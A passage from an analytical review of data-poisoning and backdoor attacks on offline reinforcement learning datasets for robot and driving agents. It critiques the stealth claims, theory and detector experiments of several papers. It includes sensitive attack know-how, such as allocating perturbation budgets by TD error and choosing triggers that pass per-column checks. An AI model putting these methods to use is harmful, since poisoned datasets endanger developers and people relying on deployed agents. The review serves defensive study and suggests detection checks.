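Franzmeyer and colleagues found that software or human inspection can detect existing attacks of this type, which limit only the size of each change. A person watching the agent's observations can often see that the motion is physically wrong.

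An attacker who poisons a dataset has an advantage here because most of the rows are honest. If a share ρ of the rows comes from another distribution, and we treat the rows as independent draws, the divergence per row cannot exceed −ln(1 − ρ). For ρ = 1% that is about 0.01, far below the 0.23 in the example. But a file may have a million rows, and small amounts of evidence add up. The harder problem for the developer is that such a test needs the honest distribution for comparison, which someone who has just downloaded the only copy of a dataset doesn't have.

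### The compromises in BAFFLE

An attacker who plants a backdoor has to balance all five quantities. In the BAFFLE attack, Gong and colleagues kept the false rewards unremarkable and used median velocities so that the trigger would not be "too eye-catching". A more extreme trigger would be easier for the agent to distinguish from normal driving or walking, but also easier for an inspector to find.

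They faced a similar choice between adding false rows to the file and overwriting honest ones. Adding rows keeps all the honest data but changes the size of the dataset, which a developer could notice. The two methods differed by only 0.9% in normal performance, on average over four tasks and four poisoning rates, so they chose to overwrite rows. They also picked the rows at random. When reviewers objected that a cleverer choice might make the attack stronger, they replied that random rows have no pattern for a detector to find.

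Altering 10% of the Walker2D file, however, produces 100,000 rows with exactly the same three velocities and the same reward. Unaltered readings from a physics simulator rarely repeat to the last decimal place, so a simple count of repeated values should find the altered rows in seconds. Gong and colleagues do not report running this check.

An attacker could probably fix this by blurring the trigger slightly. When Gong and colleagues added random noise to the trigger shown to trained agents, the average damage fell only from 31.0% to 30.4%, so the agents clearly do not need an exact match. But they did not test a blurred trigger in the training data.

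The attack by Wang and colleagues that relies on deletion requests leaves a larger trace of the same kind. It alters whole episodes, giving every row in them the same six velocity readings and the same reward. For the Hopper robot, those six are all the velocities in the state, so the recorded joint angles change from row to row while the recorded speeds stay constant. Wang and colleagues run no detector. They define concealment as a small enough drop in return on whatever test the developer chooses, and say that this does not guarantee "invisibility to every audit".

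### Dividing a fixed budget

*Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Qiu, Zhao and Li, 2025) presents Global Budget Allocation, a method for deciding how an attacker should divide a limited amount of change among the rows.

The method starts from how an algorithm learns from one row. Let δ be the row's TD error. Training tries to reduce ½δ², and the size of the resulting adjustment to the model is

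|δ| × (how strongly the model's parameters affect the value estimate for that row)

Qiu and colleagues treat the second factor as roughly the same everywhere. They also leave out a correction for how the parameters interact, which is too expensive to compute for a large network. That leaves |δ| as a measure of how much each row matters. If εᵢ is how far the attacker moves row i, the problem becomes:

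maximise Σ|δᵢ|εᵢ, subject to Σεᵢ² ≤ C

The standard way to solve this is to put a price λ on each unit of squared change and maximise

Σ|δᵢ|εᵢ − λ(Σεᵢ² − C)

At the best allocation, a slight increase in any εᵢ must gain exactly as much as it costs. That means |δᵢ| − 2λεᵢ = 0, or

εᵢ = |δᵢ| / 2λ

Since λ is the same for every row, the attacker should change each row in proportion to its TD error. Using the whole budget gives εᵢ = |δᵢ| · √(C / Σδⱼ²), and the objective is then √(C · Σδⱼ²).

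Take three rows with TD errors of 4, 2 and 1, and a budget of 21. All four allocations below use the whole budget.

| Allocation | Changes to the three rows | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to TD error | 4, 2, 1 | 21.0 |
| Equal changes to the top two rows | 3.24, 3.24, 0 | 19.4 |
| Equal changes to all rows | 2.65, 2.65, 2.65 | 18.5 |
| Everything on the top row | 4.58, 0, 0 | 18.3 |

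The proportional rule beats dividing the budget equally by 13%, and its advantage would be larger if the TD errors were more unequal. Putting the whole budget on the most important row does worst because the budget counts the square of each change, so one change of size 2 uses as much as four changes of size 1.

The derivation is correct, but the resulting formula is optimal only for this objective, which is a stand-in for damage to the learned policy. The formula also changes every row with a nonzero TD error, whereas the experiments alter between 1% and 10% of the data, so the attack needs a separate rule for selecting rows.

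The experiments compare Global Budget Allocation with three simpler attacks. The first adds random noise to random rows. The second also picks random rows but changes them in the most harmful direction, as estimated from a trained model. The third, called "local greedy", picks rows with high TD errors and changes each by the same amount. These are the returns of CQL agents on Walker2D, where an agent trained on clean data gets 3,718.

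| Rows altered | Magnitude | Random noise | Random rows, harmful direction | Local greedy | Global Budget Allocation | Loss from Global Budget Allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 3,152 | 2,129 | 929 | 681 | 81.7% |
| 2% | 0.25 | 3,084 | 2,331 | 1,417 | 795 | 78.6% |
| 5% | 0.1 | 3,619 | 3,528 | 2,626 | 2,188 | 41.1% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 3,595 | 3,412 | 2,987 | 2,693 | 27.6% |

Random noise of magnitude 0.05 in a tenth of the rows lowers the return only from 3,718 to 3,595, so CQL can tolerate a fair amount of ordinary recording error. The attacks do their damage by choosing which rows to change and in which direction.

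Most of the advantage over random noise comes from those two choices. The proportional rule adds a smaller amount, and sometimes nothing. At 1.5% of rows and a magnitude of 0.33, the local greedy attack does more damage than Qiu and colleagues' method, leaving a return of 859 compared with 924, although they write that their method wins in every configuration.

The table does not fairly compare a few large changes with many small ones, though it seems to show that the few large changes are worse. The rate multiplied by the magnitude is 0.005 in every row shown, but the budget in the derivation is a sum of squares. The rate multiplied by the squared magnitude is 0.0025 in the top row and 0.00025 in the bottom row, so the 1% attack has ten times the budget of the 10% attack by the measure that Qiu and colleagues adopt. With an equal budget, the 10% attack could have used a magnitude of about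 0.16, but they did not run that experiment. They also don't explain what a single magnitude means for a method that gives every data row a different one.

The headline result combines a low poisoning rate with a very large change to each poisoned row. The magnitude of 0.5 is ten times what Zhou and colleagues normally use, so even a simple check for extreme values has a reasonable chance of detecting the change.

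According to the abstract, the perturbations nevertheless evade "state-of-the-art statistical and spectral defenses". The paper contains no detection experiment, so this claim is unsupported. Its results are all returns, and they cover only Walker2D, although the set-up lists three robots.

Zhou and colleagues altered 1% of the same task's data at a magnitude of 0.05 and cut the CQL agent's return by 86%. Qiu and colleagues altered ten times as many rows at the same nominal magnitude but cut it by only 27.6%. The two groups may measure magnitude differently, and Zhou and colleagues choose rows by how rare the behaviour in them is, not by their TD errors. Even so, the gap is large enough to make it risky to treat either figure as typical.

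### Triggers that stay within the normal range

Zhao and colleagues, a group that includes all three researchers behind Global Budget Allocation, designed the backdoor attack CS-GBA to have a trigger that is distinctive to the agent but unremarkable to an inspector. They choose a sensor reading that is strongly correlated with the others, set it to its 95th percentile in the poisoned rows, and leave the other readings unchanged. In clean data, that reading is at least as high in one row in twenty, so a check on each column's range would not detect the change.

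The combination of readings, however, is rare. Zhao and colleagues say it falls in a "low-density region of the joint distribution", which makes it a good trigger. Suppose two readings follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.9. When one is at its average, the other is usually within about 0.44 standard deviations of its own average. The 95th percentile is 1.64 standard deviations above average, or 3.8 times that spread, and honest data would reach it about once in 12,000 such rows. A test that looked at the two columns together would find the trigger easily, but people who check one column at a time would miss it. Robot data doesn't follow bell curves so neatly, but the same principle applies.

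Zhao and colleagues say that the attack bypasses "OOD detection", meaning the detection of out-of-distribution data, or data unlike the training data. In their experiments, this refers to the conservatism built into algorithms such as CQL. Getting past that is an achievement, but CQL isn't designed to detect tampering. They run no anomaly detector, and measure stealth only by the agent's return when the trigger is absent.

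Their rewards may be easier to notice than BAFFLE's. In the text describing the method, each poisoned row gets the maximum reward, but in the listed algorithm it gets the 75th percentile. If the maximum is used, 5% of the rows in the file would have the highest reward in the dataset.

Judged by the agent's return, CS-GBA does fairly well. On Walker2D, the CQL agent's return drops from 3,430 without the trigger to 452 when the trigger appears every 10 steps. The return under BAFFLE in the same tests is 1,336, although BAFFLE altered twice as many rows. The advantage depends heavily on how often the trigger appears. When it appears every 20 steps, the CS-GBA agent still gets 3,166.

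Poisoning more of the data strengthens the backdoor but can ruin the agent's normal behaviour. The table shows the return CQL agents earned with no trigger present when Zhao and colleagues doubled the share of rows they altered.

| Task | 5% of rows altered | 10% of rows altered |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 3,430 | 2,382 |
| Half-Cheetah | 4,726 | 4,696 |
| Hopper | 1,941 | 937 |

The loss in untriggered performance depends on the dataset as well as the poisoning rate. BAFFLE's average loss of 3.4% at a rate of 10% came from experiments in which the Hopper data included expert recordings. When Zhao and colleagues repeated BAFFLE on the medium Hopper data, the CQL agent's untriggered return was 951, against about 2,000 for an agent trained on clean data. A developer would probably not release a Hopper agent that performs at half the usual level.

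They blame BAFFLE's median trigger for part of this. Median values are common, so the agent may mistake ordinary states for triggered ones and misbehave when the trigger is absent. Replacing their trigger with a median one did reduce the untriggered return on Hopper from 1,941 to 978. But keeping their trigger and replacing their method of choosing bad actions reduced it almost as far, to 997. Their explanation may be right, but Hopper also seems fragile enough that several kinds of change can sharply reduce the return. On Half-Cheetah, the median trigger lowered the untriggered return by less than 1%.

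### What the detectors found

Tests of detectors usually report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged rows that are poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned rows that the detector flags. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high.

Zhou and colleagues tested one detector, GradCon, on data from three robot tasks with 5% of rows altered. *Backpropagated Gradient Representations for Anomaly Detection* (Kwon, Prabhushankar and colleagues, 2020) introduced GradCon, which trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, on normal images. For each new image, GradCon calculates how the network's weights would have to change to reconstruct it well. A network trained on images of the digit 0, for example, would need larger changes to reconstruct a 5 than another 0.

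| Data | Average precision | Average recall | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 7.6% | 24.7% | 12.0% |
| Poisoned | 7.8% | 24.8% | 12.5% |

Zhou and colleagues contrast these scores with GradCon's F1 scores of over 87% on other datasets, and conclude that the poisoned rows are almost undetectable.

The scores for clean data are puzzling because a clean file has no poisoned rows. Every flag is a false alarm, so precision should be zero and recall is undefined. Zhou and colleagues don't say what they counted as a correct detection. They may have scored the same rows before and after altering them. If so, the experiment would show that the alterations did not make those rows look odder, which would be a modest point in the attack's favour.

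It would also show that the rows were slightly odd to begin with. If 5% of rows are poisoned, flagging rows at random gives a precision of 5%, and GradCon's precision was 7.8%. That is too low to be useful, but it is what one might expect if the attack selects rare behaviour.

Gong and colleagues tested three detectors on BAFFLE, each of them on agents trained with nine algorithms:

- Activation clustering feeds observations to the trained agent and records the activity in the second-to-last layer of its network. It reduces each record to three numbers and sorts them into two groups. If one group has less than 35% of the observations, the method labels that group as poisoned.
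- Spectral signatures looks for observations whose internal activity stands out along the main direction of variation, and removes a fixed number of them. Gong and colleagues set that number to 1.2 times the true count of poisoned rows, which a real developer would not know.
- Neural Cleanse searches for a small change to the input that pushes the model towards one particular output, and treats an unusually small one as a likely trigger.

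| Task | Average F1, clustering | Average F1, clustering and spectral | Best F1 for any one agent | Agents caught by Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0 of 9 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0 of 9 |
| Walker2D | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.82 | 1 of 9 |
| Carla-Lane | 0.42 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 1 of 9 |

Gong and colleagues emphasise the poor average detection scores, but some individual results were better. In the driving task, clustering the CQL agent's activity found every poisoned observation with no false alarms. Clustering's F1 score was 0.94 for IQL, 0.92 for TD3+BC and 0.68 for behavioural cloning. On Walker2D, clustering scored 0.82 with the CQL agent, and spectral signatures scored 0.68 with the IQL agent.

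The average over algorithms is the wrong measure for judging whether a dataset is safe to share, because the developer can choose which algorithm to use for inspection. All nine agents in a task learned from poisoned versions of the same data. A developer who planned to deploy a BCQ agent, for which clustering found nothing in the driving task, could first train a CQL agent just to screen the dataset. The attacker has to get past every combination of algorithm and detector that the developer might try.

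A developer would not know in advance that CQL was the agent to trust, and some of the other agents would produce false alarms. But these alarms are easy to check, because the flagged driving images would all have a white square in the same corner and the flagged Walker2D rows would share three identical velocities. No combination did well for Hopper and Half-Cheetah, so the claim that these detectors miss the attack is much stronger there.

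### Why these detectors may not suit the data

Activation clustering, spectral signatures and Neural Cleanse come from work on classifiers, and GradCon comes from work on detecting unusual images. Robot-control agents and their data differ from both settings in relevant ways.

Activation clustering is normally applied to a classifier's inputs one class at a time. Among all the images labelled "stop sign", for example, those with a trigger tend to form their own group. Robot actions are continuous, so there are no classes to cluster within. If a clustering method has to divide a walking robot's states into two groups, it may separate steps on the left foot from steps on the right. Neural Cleanse has a related problem because it is designed for triggers that lead to one fixed output. In BAFFLE, the bad action depends on the state, and Gong and colleagues say this is why Neural Cleanse fails.

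Kwon and colleagues designed GradCon to find images from unfamiliar classes or taken under abnormal conditions. An image of a 5 among images of zeros is a much bigger departure than a robot state with a few shifted readings, so the comparison between 87% and 12% is weak evidence of how well Zhou and colleagues hid their changes. A network can also learn the edges and textures in images, but a Walker2D row, with 17 numbers for the state and 6 for the action, has no such structure. Finally, the detector needs normal training data, and if a developer trains it on the downloaded file, it learns to treat the poisoned rows as normal.

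The medium datasets also contain many unusual rows that no attacker altered, because they come from half-trained robots that stumble and fall. A real stumble may look stranger than a carefully altered step. A detector that checks one row at a time cannot use the best clue available, which is whether each state could have followed from the one before.

The GradCon experiment did not check whether the detector works on this kind of data at all. Zhou and colleagues could have inserted some obviously corrupted rows, such as random numbers or a robot with its torso below the ground, and counted how many GradCon found. Its failure to find the subtle changes would be evidence of stealth if it caught these obvious ones, but not if it missed them too.

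*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), which describes backdoors in driving agents, relies on an even weaker check. It plots the total reward of each trajectory against its total cost. The plots for clean and poisoned data look much alike, and the paper concludes that the triggers have a negligible effect on the dataset. But it also mentions that the poisoned trajectories are typically much shorter than the normal ones and have lower rewards, so sorting the dataset by trajectory length might be enough to find many of them.

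In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured the footprints of ten backdoor attacks on image classifiers in the input image, the model's internal representation of it, and the model's parameters. No family of attacks had a small footprint in all three. Attacks that warp an image or reduce its range of colours almost imperceptibly can still leave clear traces inside the model. One attack optimised to leave few traces in the parameters tends to need larger changes to the image. An attack can also seem well hidden because it has failed to plant a working backdoor, so Tajalli and colleagues warn against interpreting a small footprint without checking the success rate.

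*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) tests 12 attacks against 17 defences and supports a similar conclusion. Most of the attacks are designed to evade one type of defence, and defences that examine the model's parameters easily weakened even the leading "stealthy" ones. The same pattern may not hold for offline reinforcement learning, where there are far fewer detectors to try, but it is a good reason to treat one detector's failure to find an attack as weak evidence that the attack is hidden.

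An attacker cannot improve the disguise of poisoned data that people have already downloaded, but developers can run detectors developed later on those copies. This helps only if developers check for poisoning. The team that cleaned the LeRobot community pool checked for missing videos and broken formats, and an attack would not need to be stealthy to pass those checks.

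## How could altering one per cent of a dataset ruin a policy?

One per cent of a dataset can matter a great deal if it holds nearly all the data on a necessary skill. Zhou and colleagues built their attack, Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage (CSDPC), on this idea. The attack alters the rarest behaviour in a file until it resembles common behaviour. Agents trained on the altered files lost 83% of their return on average, or 90% with a stronger version of the attack. But the theory meant to explain these losses has serious gaps, and the experiments don't clearly show that lost coverage caused them.

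### Finding and erasing rare behaviour

Take an invented driving log, cut into 10,000 sequences of five steps each. The attack has four stages:

1. Group similar steps. K-means clustering, a standard method for sorting rows of numbers by similarity, puts every state-action pair into one of a few groups, which Zhou and colleagues call decision units. In the driving log, the groups might correspond to going straight, braking, turning left and turning right.
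2. Merge repeats. Each sequence becomes a list of five units, and the attacker collapses consecutive repeats into one. Four steps of straight driving and one of turning left become "straight, left", and so do one step of straight driving and four of turning left. The shortened list is a decision pattern.
3. Count how often each pattern occurs. The attacker selects sequences with the rarest patterns until they reach the poisoning rate.
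4. Nudge the selected sequences. For each one, the attacker generates several slightly altered versions within the limit η, works out which pattern each version now has, and keeps the version whose pattern is most common in the file.

| Pattern in the driving log | Sequences |
|---|---|
| Straight | 9,200 |
| Straight, left | 360 |
| Straight, right | 340 |
| Straight, brake, left | 60 |
| Straight, brake, right | 40 |

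An attacker with a poisoning rate of 1% can alter 100 sequences, which in this log is every sequence where the car brakes before a turn. If all the changes succeed, the file still has plenty of straight driving and gentle turns, but no examples of a car slowing for a sharp bend. An agent trained on it could drive well for miles and then leave the road at a sharp bend.

The groups in the experiments are cruder than this. For Walker2D, Zhou and colleagues sorted rows of 23 numbers into eight groups, because adding more no longer improved the fit much. In a stronger version of the attack, the attacker trains an agent on the clean data and groups the rows by the features that the agent's network computes from them, rather than by the raw numbers.

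The fourth stage is the hardest to reconcile with the driving example. A change of 5% will not turn a sharp left into straight driving. It can move a step into another group only if the step was already close to the boundary. The step's label then changes, but its numbers still describe something very like a car braking for a bend, and the developer's algorithm learns from the numbers, not the labels. Zhou and colleagues observe that larger changes move more steps into a different group and erase more rare patterns, but they don't report how many rare patterns disappeared at 5%.

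### Measuring coverage

Researchers often measure coverage with the concentrability coefficient, C. Let d(s, a) be how often the policy that the developer hopes to learn takes action a in state s, with later steps counting for less. Let μ(s, a) be how often the same pair appears in the dataset. Then

C = the largest value of d(s, a) / μ(s, a)

Suppose braking for a bend makes up 1% of the driving log but 2% of what a good policy would do, because the car will be used on winding roads. The ratio is 2 for braking and 98/99 for all other driving, so C is 2. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that C is always at least 1, and that a value near 1 means the data look like a recording of the desired policy. C cannot be below 1 because both sets of frequencies add up to 1, so the policy cannot do everything less often than the data do.

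Coverage in this sense limits learning. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves that without some limit on C, efficient learning is impossible even from benign data.

Zhou and colleagues take from earlier work a bound on how far the policy falls short of the best possible one:

average of [Q*(s, a) − Q(s, a)] ≤ 2 · R_max · C · ε / (1 − γ)

Here Q* is the value of an action under the best policy, and Q is its value under the policy in question. R_max is the largest possible reward, and ε is the error in the learner's estimates on data like the dataset. With R_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 2C, which is 4 in the driving example. An attacker who halves the share of braking rows raises C to 4 and the bound to 8.

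A higher bound allows a larger error but does not cause one. For example, the agent might learn to handle sharp bends from the gentle turns that remain, in which case its performance would not change.

C also depends entirely on the worst-covered pair. *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) instead averages the squared ratios and shows that this average never exceeds C. In the driving example, halving the braking rows doubles C but raises the average only from 1.01 to 1.05, because the policy spends little time braking for bends. Neither number reflects that one mistake at a bend can end the journey.

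### From one step to five

An agent acts in sequences, so Zhou and colleagues extend the coefficient to them. For a sequence τ of l steps, C_τ is the largest ratio between how likely the policy is to produce τ and how likely τ is in the data. The environment responds to an action in the same way whoever takes it, so its probabilities cancel. What remains is a product over the l steps:

[π(a₀|s₀) / μ(a₀|s₀)] × [π(a₁|s₁) / μ(a₁|s₁)] × …

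where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and μ(a|s) is the same probability for whoever recorded the data. If no factor is larger than C, the product cannot be larger than Cˡ. With C = 2 and l = 5, that is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32.

Zhou and colleagues then replace C with Cˡ in the error bound and conclude that poor coverage of sequences increases the bound exponentially. In the driving example, the bound for five-step sequences rises from 64 to 2 × 4⁵ = 2,048 after the attacker halves the braking rows.

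This bound of 2,048 applies to a discounted sum of five value errors. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the sum cannot exceed about 490 whatever the attacker does, and the bound, though true, gives no information.

There is also a gap in the derivation. C limits how much more often the policy visits a state-action pair than the data do, whereas the product contains ratios of action probabilities within a state. The two are related by

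π(a|s) / μ(a|s) = [d(s, a) / μ(s, a)] × [μ(s) / d(s)]

so the ratio on the left can be larger than C wherever the policy visits a state less often than the data do. Suppose a junction makes up 10% of the log but 1% of the policy's driving. The recorded drivers turned left there 1% of the time, and the policy always does. Turning left at the junction is then 0.1% of the log and 1% of the policy's driving, a visit ratio of 10. The ratio of action probabilities is 100. If the other visit ratios are all smaller, C is 10 and the supposed limit fails by a factor of ten.

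The power law does hold if one limits the action ratios and accounts for how often each sequence's first state occurs. Zhou and colleagues make neither assumption explicit. They do acknowledge that their analysis assumes independence between steps, and they suspect that correlated changes could reduce coverage by more than their bounds allow.

Even with that repair, the exponential bound on the error is looser than it needs to be. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the single-step bound can be applied to each of the l errors separately. For sequences that start at a typical point in the policy's run, the total is then at most l times the single-step bound. This replaces 32 with 5 × 2 = 10 for five-step sequences, and 512 with 18 for nine-step sequences. Halving the braking rows would double this new bound, whereas it would multiply the five-step exponential bound by 32.

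Other theoretical work also avoids the exponential. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) bounds how much larger the average square of any quantity summed over an episode of H steps can be under a new policy than under the one that recorded the data. The ratio is at most about H³ · C, ignoring constants and logarithms. For C = 2, this is larger than the exponential at five steps (250 against 32) but much smaller at 20 steps (16,000 against about a million). *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses the same result to analyse learning from feedback on whole episodes, where the error also depends on single-step coverage and not on that coverage raised to the power H.

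### Rare, erased and needed

Zhou and colleagues say that their attack works by raising C_τ, but their definition takes the largest ratio only over sequences present in the data, to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose a pattern makes up 2% of the policy's behaviour and 0.1% of the data, a ratio of 20, and the next largest ratio is 3. Erasing half of the pattern's occurrences from the data raises C_τ to 40. Erasing all of them removes the pattern from the calculation, so C_τ falls to about 3 and coverage appears to have improved, even though the attack has succeeded completely.

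Without the exclusion, C_τ would become infinite when the pattern disappeared. That fits the intuition better, but almost every exact sequence is missing even from clean continuous robot data, so C_τ would usually be infinite there too. A usable measure would have to compare the frequencies of clusters or patterns. Zhou and colleagues count patterns to choose their targets, but they don't estimate C or C_τ for any dataset before and after poisoning, so their experiments don't test the theory directly.

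The ratio also depends on how often a good policy would produce a sequence, so a sequence's rarity in the data hurts coverage only if a good policy needs it. The attack, however, ranks patterns only by how often they occur in the data. Some of the rarest sequences in the medium datasets may be stumbles that a good policy would never produce, and in theory erasing those should do no harm. The attack must therefore be removing something more useful, or doing its damage in another way.

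### The measured losses

Zhou and colleagues tested CSDPC on four tasks with four algorithms: CQL, BEAR, BCQ and behavioural cloning. They altered 1% of each dataset with η = 0.05. The attacker could read and change the whole dataset. The table shows returns averaged over the four algorithms, with the average loss in brackets.

| Task | Clean data | Attack using raw data | Attack using learned features |
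|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 2,203 | 285 (87%) | 161 (92%) |
| Hopper | 2,888 | 315 (89%) | 199 (93%) |
| Half-Cheetah | 4,456 | 641 (86%) | 527 (88%) |
| Carla-Lane | 283 | 92 (68%) | 46 (85%) |

These give overall averages of 83% and 90%. The abstract reports only the higher figure, which applies to an attacker who first trains an agent and extracts its features. The features help most in the driving task. A likely reason is that camera images can differ in thousands of pixels and still require the same steering, so clusters of raw pixels are only weakly related to driving behaviour.

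The damage varies little between algorithms, and a fifth algorithm, advantage weighted actor-critic (AWAC), lost 85% on Walker2D. Raising the poisoning rate to 5% increases the average losses only to 89% and 93%. Larger changes also make little difference. On Walker2D with 1% of the data altered, the CQL agent's return is 438 at η = 0.05 and 299 at η = 0.25. Since most of the damage occurs at the lowest settings tested, results below 1% would be useful, but Zhou and colleagues did not test such rates.

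The results for behavioural cloning are the hardest to explain. Its return on Half-Cheetah fell from 4,017 to 516, but it doesn't estimate values, so a theory about errors in value estimates does not apply to it. It also tries to reproduce the recorded behaviour, which should keep its coefficient close to 1, and 1 to any power is still 1. Zhou and colleagues treat this result as a sign that the attack is general, but it equally suggests that their theory does not explain the damage.

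The result is even more surprising because the changes are so small. The robots' torques range from −1 to 1, so at η = 0.05 each recorded torque can move by less than 0.05, and only in one row out of a hundred. A network that imitates the altered file should give almost the same torques as before in nearly every situation. The changes to the states may matter more, because the limit allows large changes to small sensor readings, and small errors can also build up over an episode. But in experiments by Qiu and colleagues, random noise of a similar size barely affected CQL, even when it was added to a tenth of the rows. The result is possible, but it is the one that most needs repeating.

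A single training run is weak evidence in this field. Zhou and colleagues list one random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) for each simulator, 0 for MuJoCo and 5 for Carla, and give no error ranges. They averaged over 50 test episodes, which measures one trained agent more precisely but doesn't show how much the result would change if they retrained it. CQL agents trained on clean Walker2D data had a return of 3,132 in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, 3,718 in Qiu and colleagues', and 2,664 in Fu and colleagues'. Still, an unlucky seed is unlikely to explain a fall to 438, let alone similar falls in all 16 combinations of task and algorithm.

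It is also unclear which Hopper data they used. They say they used the medium version, but report a return of 3,450 for behavioural cloning on clean data. Fu and colleagues got 924 with behavioural cloning on the medium data and 3,621 on the medium-expert data. The medium data records a half-trained robot, and a policy that imitates it could hardly score nearly four times what Fu and colleagues got, so the experiment may have used the medium-expert data. One per cent of that dataset would be 20,000 rows instead of 10,000.

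### Lost coverage or false records?

Zhou and colleagues found that CSDPC did more damage than either deleting the rare sequences or adding small perturbations that were not aimed at producing a common pattern. This held at several poisoning rates and with both raw data and learned features. They suggest that replacement does more damage because it eliminates the rare patterns and also changes the distribution of the common ones.

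Under that explanation, the false rows themselves do part of the harm. The attack leaves the rewards alone, so an altered row pairs the original reward with a situation and an action that never occurred together. This gives the learner wrong information, whereas deleting the row would only leave it to guess from similar honest rows. Adding the false rows to the file while keeping the originals would separate this harm from the effect of losing the originals. The rare behaviour would still be there, so any damage would have to come from the false rows. Gong and colleagues compared adding with overwriting for their backdoor, but Zhou and colleagues report no such test.

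Other experiments varied one part of the attack at a time, mostly against CQL on Walker2D with 1% of the data altered:

| Variation | Clean return | Poisoned return | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attack | 3,132 | 438 | 86% |
| Repeats not merged | 3,132 | 971 | 69% |
| 6 groups instead of 8 | 3,132 | 689 | 78% |
| 10 groups instead of 8 | 3,132 | 626 | 80% |
| CQL that learns from five-step returns | 3,296 | 297 | 91% |

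Merging repeats makes the biggest difference, and it cut the number of distinct patterns by nearly 80%. Without merging, a common behaviour such as starting a turn produces many five-step lists, depending on the step where the turn begins, and some of these lists are rare only by accident. The attacker then wastes part of the budget on behaviour that the agent can easily learn from other rows. This is reasonable evidence that the choice of rows matters, though it doesn't show why.

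The result for five-step CQL only weakly supports the theory. This version adds up five recorded rewards, instead of one, before it relies on an estimate. Zhou and colleagues expected lost sequences to do more harm to an algorithm that depends more on sequences, and the loss did rise from 86% to 91%. But when every target spans five steps, each altered row also enters more of the learner's targets, so false records would also increase the loss. Changing only the number of groups moved the loss by six to eight points, so a five-point difference from one seed is weak evidence.

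Zhou and colleagues also compared consecutive with scattered changes. They found critical sequences of ten steps and altered either five steps in a row or five steps spread out. The consecutive changes did slightly more damage in all four comparisons. The loss was 85% against 83% for raw data and 88% against 87% for learned features, and at a 5% poisoning rate the gaps were two and three percentage points. But if scattered changes do almost as much damage as consecutive ones, sequence-level coverage cannot be the main explanation.

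The attack also became stronger as the sequence length increased from one step to three, five, seven and nine. This agrees with the theory, since Cˡ grows with l, but it would also happen if longer sequences simply gave the attacker a better way of finding unusual behaviour.

Their attacks were weaker when they chose sequences at random or by either of two measures from earlier work on online agents, one of which uses estimated values. They argue that high-value sequences, such as fast driving on a straight road, tend to be common, and that altering a few makes little difference because the agent sees so many others like them. This explanation is plausible, and it doesn't depend on the power law.

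Attackers can also find vulnerable rows by TD error instead of rarity. The same group had already published an attack that does this. In *Stealthy data poisoning attack method on offline reinforcement learning in unmanned systems*, Zhou, Man and colleagues (2024) reported a loss of 84% with 1% of the data altered, almost exactly what CSDPC achieves with raw data. The two attacks may pick many of the same rows, because learners tend to have large errors where examples are scarce. But the 2024 attack does about as much damage without considering sequences or coverage.

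A later attack suggests that the choice of rows matters much less when the false rows are harmful enough. *Reward-Free Action Poisoning in Offline RL via Conditional Shapley Value Estimation* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that replaces recorded actions with harmful ones instead of nudging them. It scores each action by how much it contributes to the episode's success and replaces the most important ones. On the Half-Cheetah medium-expert data, this cut BCQ's score from 86.7 to 23.2, while replacing actions at randomly chosen steps cut it to 24.8. The choice mattered more for CQL on the same data, with scores of 18.7 for chosen steps and 43.4 for random ones. He and colleagues don't state what share of the actions they replaced, so we can't infer much from these results about how much damage 1% can do.

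Some of the reported error ranges are wide. An IQL agent scored 62.4 ± 15.3 when random steps in the Walker2D data were poisoned. Variation that large would obscure most of the differences between versions of CSDPC.

### Comparisons with other attacks

Zhou and colleagues report that CSDPC reduces the returns of CQL agents by 91% to 97% on the three robot tasks, while BAFFLE reduces them by 48% to 59%. CSDPC also alters less data than BAFFLE, which altered 10%. But the two attacks have different goals, so neither could replace the other. The BAFFLE figures are the losses from 20 triggered steps, whereas a CSDPC agent fails all the time.

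The same comparison includes three attacks on agents trained online with an algorithm called PPO. Those attacks change what a trained agent observes, so they don't poison a dataset.

The figures for CSDPC in that comparison come from its strongest version, with learned features and 5% of the data altered. Zhou and colleagues label them as results for CQL, but they match the averages over all four algorithms that appear in another of their tables:

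| Task | Loss given for CQL in the comparison | CQL's loss in the detailed results | Average over four algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 97% | 98% | 97% |
| Half-Cheetah | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Walker2D | 96% | 94% | 96% |

The error is too small to affect any conclusion. Zhou and colleagues also give the average clean return for Hopper as 2,613, although the four returns it summarises average 2,888. Such mistakes are common in research papers, but they are a reason to want the code, which the team does not appear to have released.

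No other group seems to have published a test of CSDPC. The closest is a "local greedy" baseline that Qiu and colleagues adapted from the 2024 attack based on TD errors and ran with five seeds. With 1% of the rows altered, it did comparable damage to CQL on Walker2D, but its changes were nominally ten times as large as Zhou and colleagues' usual limit. The adapted version may be weaker than the original.

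## What changes when the attacker reaches only part of the data?

In the main CSDPC experiments, the attacker could read and change the entire file, which someone who uploads a few recordings to a shared collection cannot do. Zhou and colleagues therefore also tested attackers who could reach only part of the Walker2D data. They found that an attacker with access to 1% of the data still did most of the damage that an attacker with full access did. But the attacker in this experiment had a combination of powers that few contributors have, and it is unclear how many rows the attack altered.

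### Reading, editing and adding

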